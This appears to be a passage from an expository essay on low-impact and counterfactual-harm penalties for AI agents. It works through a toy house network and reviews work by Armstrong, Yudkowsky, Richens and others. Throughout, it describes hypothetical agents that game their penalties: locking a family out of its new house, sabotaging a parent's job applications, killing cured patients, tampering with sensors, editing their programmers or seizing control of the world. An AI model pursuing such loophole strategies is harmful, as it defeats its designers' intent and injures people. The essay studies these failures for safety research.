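A house's follow-on effects, such as changes to its owner's career and the local economy, all count towards the distance from ∅. An agent can avoid these effects by building the house and keeping its owner out. Taylor and colleagues consider this the main problem with the whole approach.

Suppose u is 1 if the new house exists and 0 if not. Then b is worth 1 − 1.8μ and l is worth 1 − μ, so l is better than b for any positive μ. The agent builds the house and locks the door if μ is between 0 and 1, and does nothing if μ is above 1.

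One could drop H from the list, on the grounds that the operators asked for the house. That lowers the impact of b to 0.8 and of s to 1.79, but it also lowers the impact of l to 0, so locking the family out counts as no impact. Defining the task as housing the family, so that u = F, does help, because the agent then chooses b whenever μ is below about 0.44 and has no reason to lock the door.

But the family's new home has consequences too. We can add a variable for whether one of the parents finds work, which happens with probability 0.7 if the family has a home and 0.2 if not. Under b this probability rises from 0.25 to 0.65, which adds 0.4 to R. The agent can avoid most of this increase by housing the family and then sabotaging the parent's job applications. Including employment in u would not solve the problem, because it would arise again with whatever the parent's wages pay for.

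Yudkowsky gives a grimmer version in the Arbital article *Low impact*. An AI asked to cure cancer with minimum impact finds the cure, then takes steps to keep the world's annual death statistics unchanged. *Worrying about the Vase*, a later forum post, says explicitly that the agent might kill as many people as it saves.

A finer list of variables partly solves this problem. If the list includes each person's survival instead of the total, saving one person and killing another changes two variables, even though the total stays the same. But the agent could still kill the patients it had cured, each at about the time cancer would have killed them. Even the individual survival variables would then keep their old probabilities, and the plan would look better than letting the patients live. Taylor and colleagues warn that the problem is especially serious for large tasks like this one, because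 a task that does more good has more good effects for the agent to prevent.

### Other ways to compare the two worlds

Armstrong and Levinstein also propose to ask how much it matters to know whether the AI came on. They take a large set 𝒰 of utility functions and a large set ℱ of facts that are compatible with both X and ¬X, and define

R = max over u′ in 𝒰 and S ⊂ ℱ of |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|.

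If R is small, news of the switch would barely change anyone's expectations about anything they care about. The AI itself, or another superintelligence, might choose 𝒰 to include the things humans may really value.

Without the extra facts, suppose 𝒰 contains three functions for the house network. The neighbour's is N, the family's is F, and the town council's is N + F, the number of households with homes. Under b, the largest change in expectation is 0.8. Under s, the council's expectation changes by only 0.19 because one household's gain nearly cancels another's loss, but the neighbour's drops by 0.99. This is a good reason to take the maximum over many functions instead of relying on one total. Under l, nobody's expectation changes, so R is zero. If 𝒰 also includes a function for someone who cares about the new building itself, all three plans score exactly 1, and the maximum no longer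 reflects any other difference between them.

Conditioning on the facts S is meant to reveal effects that an average would hide. If the agent removes a flood barrier, expectations change little when floods are rare, but they change a lot given that a flood is coming. However, the maximum isn't weighted by how likely the facts are. If ℱ is detailed enough, almost any action makes a large difference given some combination of facts. For example, given certain facts about the air, one extra breath would determine next month's weather.

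A variant in the 2012 post treats a large change in which facts matter most as a sign of a large impact. In an ordinary year, the name of the next US president matters more than whether some complicated pattern of lights and sounds could hack a human mind. If a superintelligence is trying to take over, the second fact matters more. Armstrong thought it would be extremely hard for an AI to seize power using only facts that were going to matter anyway, but said he had no clear way to measure importance.

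Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures equates low impact with being undetectable. If we can't tell from any record whether a certain person lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably changed very little. They imagine an ideal reasoner who receives random pieces of information from, say, fifty years after the switch, and they set R equal to the smallest fraction ρ of all the information that the reasoner needs before one hypothesis, X or ¬X, looks ten times likelier than the other. This has the wrong sign for a penalty, because ρ is largest when the AI leaves the fewest traces, so a designer would have to subtract something like 1 − ρ instead. Even with that correction, the penalty would be larger for a house that a family moves into than for one that stays empty, because the family leaves school records and electricity bills.

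Finally, one could compare only the shapes of the two distributions, such as their spread or number of peaks, and ignore what the variables stand for. The idea is that a powerful AI narrows the future down to outcomes that meet its goals. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that an AI could thoroughly optimise the world and still produce a distribution of the right shape. In the house network, the neighbour's house has a 99 per cent chance of standing under ∅, which gives an entropy of 0.08 bits. If the agent sets a fire that destroys the house with a probability of 99 per cent, the entropy is still 0.08 bits, so a measure of spread would be unchanged.

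### Holding the world on its course

In the comments on *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Yudkowsky objected to the approach as a whole. He wrote that an agent with a huge penalty for departures from the default course would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel the side effects of its own actions and force the world back to that course. He thought such a penalty looked like a recipe for something that will "exert lots and lots of power".

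Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was also pessimistic about the proposal but thought this criticism failed. He argued that if u is between 0 and 1, the agent will do nothing rather than incur an expected penalty above 1, so the designers need only a measure that reliably assigns a penalty of at least 1 to massive nanotechnology and less than u to some useful plan.

That reply is right but incomplete, because the agent's choice then depends on how the measure scores the nanotechnology. Suppose an ordinary plan gets u = 1 with a penalty of 0.5, and a plan that also takes control of the surroundings reduces the penalty to 0.1. The agent takes control, and the option of doing nothing doesn't change that. It seems fair not to call a formula with this result a measure of impact, but the designer still needs a formula that avoids the result.

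Much of the argument was about chaos. Yudkowsky pointed out that even transistors switching inside a sealed box eventually alter the weather. Christiano answered that the penalty depends on the probabilities the agent assigns. Suppose a hurricane occurs if an odd number of a million small events happen, and the agent changes one of these events while another is a fair coin toss. The change may affect whether the hurricane comes, but the hurricane's probability stays at one half. The agent therefore expects no difference and has nothing to cancel.

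Another commenter, Wedrifid, then described an effect that the AI could foresee. Researchers ask an AI whether a computer program ever halts. The program does halt, and the AI works out that saying so will prove a theorem, which will lead to new physics and then to a new source of energy. Refusing to answer might be worse, because it would show how much the answer matters. Every option changes the world predictably, and an agent that has to minimise change might do something drastic. Yudkowsky said he would have chosen a similar example.

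The first of Armstrong's two answers concerns refusal. In his scheme, doing nothing means outputting a blank, which is also what people would see if the random event had erased the output. If the operators destroy all traces of the AI's reasoning, they will react the same way in both cases, so a blank has no penalty, whatever it leads to. The AI in Wedrifid's story would therefore stay silent.

The second answer was to penalise the largest deviation in any measurement at any moment, with no averaging. An agent that took over the world and then undid the effects would still incur the penalty, and one extreme reading would count even among a million normal ones. Armstrong wanted measurements that chaos makes unpredictable after a small disturbance but that shift noticeably after a large one. Stock market volatility might work better than the stock index, because the AI could perhaps predict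 the index from news of its own success.

These answers improve the scheme considerably but have drawbacks. One commenter in the thread noted that the world a hundred million years from now will look very different even if the AI is used well, so the largest deviation over all time will be enormous for any useful plan. The commenter proposed giving later deviations less weight, but an agent could then delay its big changes until they incurred little penalty. Others doubted that the penalty would depend on the actual iron in the atmosphere, as Armstrong intended, rather than on the reading of an iron sensor, which the AI could tamper with. Armstrong replied that defining iron is at least much easier than defining human values. He admitted that nobody yet knew whether the method would work, and he worried most that there might be too few suitable measurements to cover all the ways an AI could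 misbehave.

Arbital later extended Yudkowsky's side of the argument with more examples of what it calls stasis incentives. The AI might edit its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had stayed idle, or spread across galaxies to keep everything there close to its default state. It might also build a weather-control system during its first task so its later tasks disturb the weather less. Armstrong's maximum would catch this last plan only if some measurement detects the control system while the AI is building it.

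### Turning the dial

Once the designers have found a satisfactory R, they still have to choose μ. Armstrong and Levinstein describe the natural procedure, which is to start with μ so high that the AI does nothing and then lower it gradually until the AI does something useful. They don't consider this very safe, because the designers might take a million steps without seeing any activity, and the next step might skip the safe range and lead to dangerous behaviour.

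The house network can produce such a jump. If l is left out and buying timber uses up some of the task's value, so that u is 0.9 for b and 1 for s, the agent does nothing until μ falls to 0.5. It then buys timber until μ is about 0.1, where it starts stripping the neighbour's house. If timber is so expensive that u is only 0.4 for b, the agent does not buy it at any value of μ, and switches directly from doing nothing to stripping the neighbour's house when μ falls to about 0.36.

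R in this example is already proportional to the change in each probability. The jump comes from the agent's switch between two separate plans, and whether a safe plan lies between them depends on prices that the designers may not know. Before building anything powerful, designers could check on small cases that R rises steadily with the amount of change, so that a third paper clip adds about as much as the second, but this check would not rule out such a jump.

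Armstrong and Levinstein think the deeper problem is that no safe range may exist. If an AI visibly accomplishes anything, people will report and discuss it, which could affect economic policy, philosophy and the future of AI research. If the AI can predict these effects, every useful act has a large impact. The 2012 post set this difficulty aside, suggesting that committing to run a million different experiments might make any one of them less newsworthy.

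Naiff and Goel add that the operators may not notice when they have left the safe range, since the AI may foresee long-term effects that they can't. Trial and error is also hard to reconcile with a requirement in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* that a method should guarantee its safety before the system first acts in the real world. Lowering μ until something happens doesn't guarantee this, because the first visible effect may be an accident.

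### Penalties that grow too fast

Remote possibilities can dominate an unbounded R, no matter how well the designers choose μ. Arbital describes a proposed penalty of the form X/Y. Yudkowsky responded by gesturing at the denominator, which could come very close to zero in some imaginable universes and so make the penalty very large.

Arbital's rule is that the penalty must not grow faster than the probability shrinks. Suppose a plan has ever stranger possible accidents, the k-th with probability 1/2ᵏ. If the k-th accident's penalty is 1.5ᵏ, the terms of the expected penalty shrink by a quarter each time and add up to 3. If the penalty is 3ᵏ, the terms grow and the sum is infinite. All plans with such accidents are then equally bad. This fault may not show up in tests, because a weak AI might never think of the strange accidents.

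The earth mover's distance carries this risk whenever d has no limit. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that realises it has pushed the Earth very slightly off balance, so that within a billion years the planets will be far from where they would have been. If d measures displaced mass, this change outweighs the death of every human being. Adding up total variation distances limits each variable's contribution to 1, but with twenty billion variables, a one-in-a-billion chance of disturbing all of them still adds 20 to R. If μ is 1, that penalty is twenty times the most the agent can gain from its task, so it would do nothing rather than take that chance.

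A cap on the penalty prevents this but makes the agent treat all disasters that reach the cap as equally bad. If μR can't exceed 1,000, an agent that stands to gain 0.5 from its task will accept any chance of disaster below one in 2,000, whether the disaster destroys a city or the whole world.

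## Changed outcomes and changed probabilities

The sum of probability differences in the last section is zero for the re-tossed weather. But half the time the weather differs from what it would have been under ∅, so a designer who thinks impact means making things turn out differently would score the re-toss as 0.5.

The choice matters once the agent can control the weather. Let w be a fifth option, in which the agent builds with bought timber, as in b, and also seeds the clouds so that rain is certain (W = 1). To count changed outcomes, we run the structural equations twice with the same noise terms, once with the agent's action and once with ∅. The measure is the expected number of variables that differ:

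R(a) = Σᵢ P(Vᵢ under a ≠ Vᵢ under ∅).

| Action | Expected changed outcomes | Summed changes in probability |
|---|---|---|
| b (bought timber) | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| w (b, plus certain rain) | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| s (stripped timber) | 3.29 | 2.79 |
| l (build, then lock out) | 1.5 | 1.0 |

For b, the first column adds 1 for the house, 0.8 for the family and 0.5 for the weather. The weather also contributes 0.5 under w, because half the time it would have rained anyway. Controlling the weather therefore adds no penalty, and an agent that had any use for rain would make it rain. Yudkowsky calls this fault chaotic permissiveness. If a butterfly's wings are enough to rearrange the whole atmosphere, any movement by the agent already changes the weather, so the agent can also choose where a hurricane forms without a further penalty. When R compares probabilities instead, the penalty for w is 0.5μ higher than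 for b.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that counting changed outcomes can also paralyse the agent. Suppose the network includes the weather on each of the next 1,000 days, and every action re-tosses all of it. Building the house then scores 501.8. If the house is worth 1, the agent does nothing until μ falls below about 0.002. With μ that low, stripping the neighbour's house adds only about 0.002 to the penalty, so the agent will do it to save a trivial sum on timber, and no value of μ makes the agent both useful and careful.

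Lindner and colleagues add that this is tolerable if only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, have chaotic effects, since the agent can do most jobs without them. But even moving around has chaotic effects, because it stirs the air. Using coarser variables helps only partly, because chaos also affects coarse things like the weather. Lindner and colleagues also reject making the agent worse at forecasting, since it needs forecasts to avoid side effects.

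### The case for probabilities

Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, and partly for that reason votes for Alice instead of Bob, which decides the election. The breakfast changed who governs, but they think it shouldn't count as high impact, because many small things could have swung an election that close. They propose to count only the changes that one could have predicted.

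Naiff and Goel reach the same conclusion with a smaller act as their example. Lifting a finger now may change the weather enough to delay a conception by a few seconds, so that a different child is born and history takes a different course. People who talk about avoiding side effects usually mean effects that someone could have roughly foreseen.

Lindner and colleagues propose applying this to agents that learn from rewards. The penalties in use at the time compared the actual course of events with one specific alternative. They suggest comparing probabilities instead, as in the last section, and averaging over every disturbance that doesn't come from the agent. In 2021 they knew of no one who had implemented this.

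These probabilities depend on how much the agent knows. Armstrong and Levinstein count its ignorance as an advantage, because an event the agent can't predict well will have about the same probability with or without it, which helps to separate accidental effects from deliberate ones. But this advantage shrinks as the agent's forecasts improve. A perfect forecaster who knew every noise term in the house network would give each outcome a probability of 0 or 1. Its score for b would then be the number of variables that b actually changes, or 2.3 on average, as in the first column. It would also regain an incentive to control the weather, since it could lower that score by steering the weather back to what it would have been under ∅.

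### A poison with no foreseeable victim

Yudkowsky objects that penalising only foreseeable effects seems to confuse the agent's beliefs with the world. He asks whether the agent may release a poison as long as it doesn't know whom the poison will hurt.

Suppose that building the house releases a poison that kills exactly one of the town's 1,000 residents, chosen at random, and that nobody would have died under ∅. Each resident's risk of death rises only from 0 to 0.001, but one death is certain. The measured impact depends on how R combines the changes in probability. If R is the largest change in any one person's risk, the impact is 0.001. If R is the sum of the changes, the impact is 1, the same as for killing a specific resident. The total variation distance between the two joint distributions is also 1, because "everyone lives" is certain under ∅ and impossible after the poison is released.

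However, the joint distribution is less reliable than it looks. Residents of real towns also die from other causes, so suppose each resident has an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so this year.

| Measure | Nobody else dies | 1% die of other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in one person's risk | 0.001 | 0.00099 |
| Sum of the changes in risk | 1 | 0.99 |
| Total variation of the joint distribution | 1 | about 0.12 |
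| Expected changed outcomes | 1 | 0.99 |

An eleventh death is hard to notice in a town that expects ten, so the two joint distributions now mostly overlap. The sum still includes almost the whole death, less the small chance that the victim was about to die anyway. If the agent finds out who will drink the poison and then recalculates R, the largest change jumps from 0.001 to 1, so an agent penalized for the largest change has a reason not to find out.

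The sum therefore works for the poison example, but it fails in a slightly different case. Suppose a contaminated well already kills one random resident a year. The agent closes the well and releases its own poison, which also kills one random resident a year. Each resident's risk and the joint distribution are unchanged, so every measure that compares probabilities gives zero. But 999 times in 1,000, the poison kills a different resident than the well would have. This changes the outcomes of two residents, so the expected number of changed outcomes is about 2.

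This case has the same formal structure as the weather example, with a death in place of rain. Any measure that ignores the change in the weather because its probabilities are unchanged must also ignore the change of victim. One could accept that and say the agent has left the town no worse off, but anyone who thinks the agent has killed somebody needs a measure based on individual cases.

People's reactions to small risks don't settle how to add them up. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross in which five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying. The situation seems worse than one certain death if the risk comes from poison gas, but acceptable if it comes from driving to buy headache pills, although five deaths are expected in both cases. Beckers and colleagues explain the difference by how people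 weight probabilities, treating familiar risks as zero and exaggerating frightening new ones. This is plausible as psychology, but a penalty that gave small risks zero weight would let the agent cause large expected harm through many small risks, as the threshold of 0.05 did earlier.

### Harm to the person who would have been well

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson do look at individual cases, but they count only changes for the worse. They start from a common philosophical account on which an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. If the agent takes action a and the outcome is y, the harm compared with a default action ∅ is

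h(a, y) = Σ P(Y* = y* | a, y) × max{0, U(∅, y*) − U(a, y)},

where the sum runs over the outcomes y* that the default might have produced in this same case, and U is the affected person's utility. The benefit is the same expression with the two utilities exchanged. The default need not be inaction. For a new drug it might be a placebo, and for a negligent doctor it might be standard care.

The two treatments that Richens and colleagues compare, mentioned earlier, are for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the other 40 per cent, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both have a recovery rate of 80 per cent. Treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived, but half of the people Treatment 2 kills would have recovered without it, so the expected harms are 0 and 0.1. The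 expected benefits are 0.3 and 0.4. Benefit minus harm is therefore 0.3 in both cases, which is the gain in the survival rate. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility.

An agent that only maximises expected utility will thus accept any extra harm that brings an equal benefit. To prevent this, they subtract λh from the utility, where λ has the same role as μ. A doctor with any positive λ prefers Treatment 1. A penalty on changed probabilities can't produce that preference, because both treatments raise the chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.8.

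They also prove a more general result about what they call factual objectives, which depend only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome that actually occurs. Ordinary rewards are of this kind, including those learned from human feedback. For any factual objective, the relation between actions and outcomes can change so that the objective favours a needlessly harmful action, meaning that another action has at least as much expected utility and does less harm. Retraining the agent in the new environment doesn't help. The theorem assumes that the person's utility depends on outcomes enough that no action's worst result is better than another's best. An objective that subtracts λh never favours a needlessly harmful action.

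The result proves that a bad change of environment exists but doesn't show that one is likely, and it uses "harmful" as Richens and colleagues define it. It also doesn't strictly cover the penalties of the last section, since these recalculate R whenever the probabilities change. But the example of the two treatments shows that these penalties still miss this kind of harm.

Penalising risk does not have the same effect as penalising harm. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages Alice's investment, which has an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds a certain $10, or cancel the investment and give her back $80. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which would turn a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. If the assistant is also penalised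 for variance, it never chooses the certain $10, because the penalty counts market swings as if the assistant had caused them. If that penalty is large enough, it cancels the investment. A harm-averse assistant never lowers her expected return, and if λ is large enough it takes the $10.

Their experiment concerns aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They took a published model, fitted to data from several randomised trials, that predicts how much a daily dose reduces symptoms, and they measured harm against a dose of zero. The most effective dose was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the curve, raising the dose adds a little benefit but a lot of harm. A lower dose reduced the expected harm by 90 per cent and the benefit by only 2 per cent. Nobody observed the harm itself. These figures were calculated from the model and depend on its assumption about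 how the same patient would have fared at another dose.

We can apply the definition to each person in the house network separately. Under s the neighbour's expected harm is 0.99. Under b and l nobody with an interest in a house is worse off than under ∅, so the harm is zero. The agent therefore has no incentive to lock the family out, because helping them incurs no penalty. However, the designer has to specify what each person wants, which low impact was supposed to make unnecessary. Chaotic effects are also a problem again. If a farmer needs rain, b harms them a quarter of the time, when it would have rained and now doesn't. For a thousand farmers, that adds up to 250 expected harms, although no farmer's chance of rain has changed.

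### Objections to the definition

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern published a rival definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022). They object, among other things, that Richens and colleagues' basic definition considers only whether the person would have fared better under the default. Suppose a military drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to destroy. The refugees would have died anyway, so the comparison shows no harm, even though the drone killed them. Richens and colleagues have a second version for such cases, which follows only chosen causal paths. Beckers and colleagues reply that this version lets the modeller pick the paths that give the wanted answer.

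They also object to measuring harm against a default action, because taking the default can then never count as harm. If the default is to follow clinical guidelines, a doctor who follows them and triggers a rare, severe allergic reaction has not harmed the patient. If the default is no treatment, a hospital that turns every patient away has harmed none of them. Impact measures have the same problem because ∅ scores zero whatever follows from it.

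Their own definition replaces the default action with a default utility, d, a level of welfare the person can reasonably expect. An action causes harm if it causes an outcome below d and some alternative would have led to a better one. To decide what caused the outcome, they may hold other facts at their actual values, such as the fact that the rebels never reached the camp. The amount of harm is the shortfall from d, or from the alternative outcome if that is lower.

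With "cured" as the default, Beckers and colleagues put the harm of Treatment 2 at 20 per cent, the share of patients it kills. Treatment 1 also does harm, because it fails to save 20 per cent of patients. If the effects of the treatments are independent, Treatment 2 would have cured four-fifths of those patients, so the harm of Treatment 1 is 16 per cent. Treatment 2 is still more harmful than Treatment 1, but by much less than before, and giving no treatment now counts as harmful too.

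Richens and colleagues respond that this definition sometimes classifies harmless actions as harmful and can be computed only in simple models. Beckers and colleagues accept that the general problem is intractable but expect real cases to involve few variables. For an impact measure, specifying d is a greater obstacle than computation. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, not tipping a waiter is harmful in the United States, where waiters count on tips, but harmless in much of Europe. A designer would have to specify such expectations for everyone the agent might affect.

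Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, find a different problem when there are more than two options. In their invented tuberculosis example, strong antibiotics are at least as likely to benefit a patient as to harm them, compared with no treatment. The same is true of weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. Yet weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would. A doctor who compares each new drug only with the last one can therefore approve both switches and end up with something worse than no treatment. These comparisons are based on how often harm occurs, not how severe it is. Comparing every option with a single fixed default would avoid this problem, but a baseline that moves with the agent's choices could allow it.

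### Fresh tosses and fixed traits

*Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) gives a deadlier version of the thousand-farmers example. A player must fire one of two guns at their own head. Each gun holds one bullet, but the default gun has six chambers and the other has seven. The rule gives switching guns 0.5 points if it saves the player and −1 point if it kills them. If the cylinders are spun independently, switching saves the player with probability 6/42 and kills them with probability 5/42. Its expected score is 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so under this rule the player should keep the more dangerous gun.

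To fix this, Gelman and Mikhaeil first calculate the chance of survival with each gun, then apply the rule to those chances. Switching then scores 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = +1/84. They don't recommend this method in every case. Suppose one snakebite antidote fails in the one-sixth of people who have a certain gene, and a new antidote fails in the one-seventh who have a different, unrelated gene. The probabilities are the same as with the guns, but particular people would die with the new antidote whom the old one would have saved, so a doctor might reasonably hesitate to switch.

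This suggests a rule for impact measures: average over events that chance decides anew each time, such as the weather, and compare case by case where the outcome depends on lasting traits, such as a family's debts. The rule would separate b from w without ignoring every harm to an unknown person. But it isn't always clear which kind of case applies. Gelman and Mikhaeil imagine a firm that is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and can choose to lose those whose number is divisible by 7 instead. The numbers are fixed traits, yet they are as arbitrary as a spin of the cylinder. The exchanged victim of the poisoned well is equally hard to classify, since the answer may depend on whether people fall victim to the poison by chance or because of their constitution.

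Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend the original rule. They prove that such preferences are consistent when stated over complete sets of potential outcomes, meaning what would happen under each option, instead of over actual outcomes alone. They also apply the roulette numbers to cash bail, which in their example prevents a new arrest for 1/7 of defendants and causes one for 5/42. A judge who thinks the state should above all avoid doing damage might well prefer release, even though it leads to slightly more arrests. They add that averaging first generally removes the asymmetry. In the roulette case, for example, 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) is positive exactly when the new gun is safer.

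### What experiments leave open

A designer who decides to count changed outcomes or harms may be unable to measure them, even with a perfect trial. In Richens and colleagues' example, a perfect trial of either treatment yields two numbers, 50 per cent survival without it and 80 per cent with it. But there are four kinds of patient: those who live either way, those who die either way, those whom the treatment saves and those whom it kills. Their shares must add up to 1, which leaves three unknown numbers, and the trial's two measurements are not enough to determine them.

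If p₀ is the survival rate without treatment and p₁ the rate with it, the share of patients whom the treatment kills can lie anywhere between

max(0, p₀ − p₁) and min(p₀, 1 − p₁).

Here the range is 0 to 0.2. Both treatments are consistent with it, and a larger trial would not tell them apart. The figures 0 and 0.1 come from the description of how the treatments work. Sawant and Stensrud note that better information about patients can narrow such ranges when outcomes are yes-or-no, but may not reduce them to a single value. Assuming that healthier patients do better under every treatment also narrows them, but no experiment can test that assumption. Similarly, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that an overseer can infer from an AI's behaviour only approximately how much harm the AI itself expects to do.

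According to Koch and colleagues, the only measures that avoid this difficulty are those that score each potential outcome separately and add up the scores. Unless such a measure favours one treatment by name, it can't distinguish Treatment 1 from Treatment 2. Scoring the outcomes separately makes the result measurable, but it misses the difference that the counterfactual definition was meant to capture.

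The expected harm under s is 0.99 for any model of the noise, because the neighbour's house is certain to be destroyed. But the 0.5 for the weather under b depends on assuming two independent coins. If the same coin decided the weather in both worlds, b would never change it, and if the second coin always landed opposite to the first, b would always change it. Across all possible models of the noise, the expected number of changed outcomes ranges from 1.8 to 3.02 for b and from 2.3 to 2.52 for w. The lower ends are the summed changes in probability from the first table, so comparing probabilities gives the smallest expected number of changed outcomes that the data permit.

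## Exempting the consequences of the task itself

Locking the family out of its new house lowers the penalty whenever the comparison is with ∅, because the family's better life counts as impact like any other effect. Taylor and colleagues, whose research agenda raised this problem, also sketch a solution. People will usually want the follow-on effects, which are causally downstream of the finished house, and usually not want the others, so the agent should pick a plan that has the follow-on effects and few others. A causal counterfactual might separate the two kinds.

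Taylor and colleagues give no formula. The one below is this text's own reading of their sketch. It compares each plan with a world in which the agent does nothing and the house exists anyway:

R(a) = Σᵢ |P(Vᵢ=1 | do(A=a)) − P(Vᵢ=1 | do(A=∅, H=1))|.

In the comparison world, the house stands on the plot even though the agent did nothing. The usual consequences of a house standing there therefore occur in that world too, and cancel out. Under do(A=∅, H=1) in the house network, the neighbour's house has its usual 99 per cent chance of standing, the family has a 90 per cent chance of a home, and the two weather outcomes remain equally likely.

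| Action | Compared with do(A=∅) | Compared with do(A=∅, H=1) |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ (nothing) | 0 | 1.8 |
| b (bought timber) | 1.8 | 0 |
| s (stripped timber) | 2.79 | 0.99 |
| l (build, then lock out) | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The three ways of building now rank in the order most people would choose. The lock adds 0.8 because a family with a new house on the plot would normally have a home. The exemption also applies to consequences further down the causal chain. If the list includes the parent's job, the chance of work is 0.65 both under b and in the comparison world, so sabotaging the job applications raises the score instead of lowering it.

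F stays on the list throughout, and only its expected value changes. A designer who removed everything downstream of H would also remove F and any penalty for the lock. Lindner and colleagues similarly propose that the designer treat the children of the goal state in the causal graph as the consequences of the task, and keep the agent from interfering with them. (Strictly, the designer should include all the descendants, since the parent's job is a grandchild in the graph.) They note that this works only for tasks with a goal state, and they leave open how to handle other tasks. For example, an agent that keeps a town's roofs in repair earns its reward gradually, and its network has no single node to set to 1.

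For any plan that builds the house, the terms of the formula are the sizes of what Judea Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, calls controlled direct effects:

E(Y_xz − Y_x*z).

The controlled direct effect is the change in Y when X goes from x* to x while an intervention holds an intermediate variable Z at z. Here X is the agent's action, x* is ∅, and Z is the house H, held at 1. Pearl warns that outside linear models the effect depends on z, as it does with the lock. If we held H at 0, its value under ∅, there would be no door to lock, so l would make no difference to anyone and would score 0. Pearl calls the effect with Z held at its value under x* the natural direct effect. His example is a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and whom the treatment helps only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect of the treatment on this patient is zero.

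### The price of not building

Doing nothing now scores 1.8, more than any way of building the house, so the measure can only rank plans that achieve the goal. If a designer still uses it as R in u − μR, with u equal to 1 if the house exists, then ∅ is worth −1.8μ and s is worth 1 − 0.99μ. An agent that can't buy timber therefore strips the neighbour's house at every value of μ. With ∅ as the baseline, a large enough μ would have made the agent do nothing instead.

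One repair gives the comparison world the same chance of a house as the plan has. For ∅ that chance is zero, so ∅ is compared with itself and scores 0, and the other scores don't change. The agent without timber then does nothing once μ exceeds about 1.01. But this version also exempts the consequences of failure. If a charity was about to build the house and the agent's clumsy preparations drive it away, the family's homelessness adds nothing to R because it follows from H = 0.

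*Low impact versus low side effects* (Armstrong, 2017) raises a different worry, that an agent may be unable to reach an ideal comparison world, such as one with no cancer and no terrible side effects. It can always reach the do-nothing world by doing nothing. If the ideal is out of reach, the agent has to choose among ways of falling short, and it might choose one that nobody likes or even understands. In Armstrong's example, the AI takes control of every human brain. It accepts a penalty on a few variables, such as the metal in people's heads, and then makes everyone act so that all the other variables match the ideal.

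In the house network, b happens to reach the ideal exactly. If only l and s were left, the agent would choose l (0.8) over s (0.99), and the house would stand empty. It would prefer l only because the lock lowers the family's chance of a home by 80 percentage points while stripping the timber lowers the neighbour's by 99, not because anyone decided that the neighbour's home matters more than the family's.

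### How sound is a house that nobody built?

Taylor and colleagues admit that "follow-on" and "intended" don't match perfectly, and mention a house that eventually collapses because its design was unsound. To model this case, let r be a rushed version of b in which the agent leaves out the bracing, and let C be 1 if the new house collapses some years later. The probability of collapse is 0.01 under b and 0.3 under r, and the other numbers are the same for both plans.

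To calculate R, the designer needs the probability of collapse under do(A=∅, H=1), and so has to specify how sound a house would be if nobody had built it. The designer can't learn this by observing the agent, because in this network a house never appears unless the agent builds it.

The designer might include the building method in H, so that its possible values are no house, a braced house and an unbraced house. Under r the agent achieves its goal by building an unbraced house. The comparison world contains the same unbraced house, with the same 0.3 chance of collapse, so r scores 0. The collapse is exempt because it is a consequence of the achieved task, and the agent skips the bracing if that saves any money.

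The designer might instead leave H as a yes-or-no variable and add a separate variable for the method, with arrows from A to the method and from the method to C. This variable needs a value when the agent does nothing, and "braced" is the natural choice. The comparison world then has a 0.01 chance of collapse, and r scores 0.29, assuming that the method only helps to predict the collapse and isn't itself one of the things being measured. If leaving out the bracing raises task value by 0.05, the agent braces the frame whenever μ is above about 0.17. The two networks describe the same building, weather and family, and differ only in how the designer drew them.

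"A house exists" is an aggregate, and aggregates cause the same difficulty in other fields. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) recounts how some diet experiments found that raising total cholesterol increased heart disease, while others found that it reduced it. Total cholesterol is mainly the sum of a harmful kind and a protective kind, and the diets raised different kinds. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) concludes more generally that an intervention on an aggregate has no well-defined effect until someone specifies how its components change.

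Epidemiologists have argued about whether such an intervention makes sense. Exercise and liposuction can bring someone to the same body-mass index with different effects on mortality, and some researchers infer that "the effect of obesity" has no meaning until one specifies the procedure. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that, on this view, states such as obesity and high blood pressure could no longer count as causes. A follow-up, the *Authors' Reply to* VanderWeele and colleagues, adds that Pearl's theory allows a modeller to set a variable to any logically possible value, as long as the model represents the relationships properly. By that standard, do(A=∅, H=1) is a legitimate intervention. But the two drawings of the house represent the relationships differently, so it matters which one does so properly.

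*Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) addresses this by requiring the modeller to specify which detailed actions carry out each high-level intervention, if necessary by assigning probabilities to the different ways of doing it. For the house, these probabilities could be based on the habits of local builders.

| Method assumed for the house nobody built | Chance of collapse in the comparison world | Score of b | Score of r |
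|---|---|---|---|
| The same as in the plan | 0.01 for b, 0.3 for r | 0 | 0 |
| Always braced | 0.01 | 0 | 0.29 |
| One builder in ten omits the bracing | 0.039 | 0.029 | 0.261 |
| Half of builders omit it | 0.155 | 0.145 | 0.145 |

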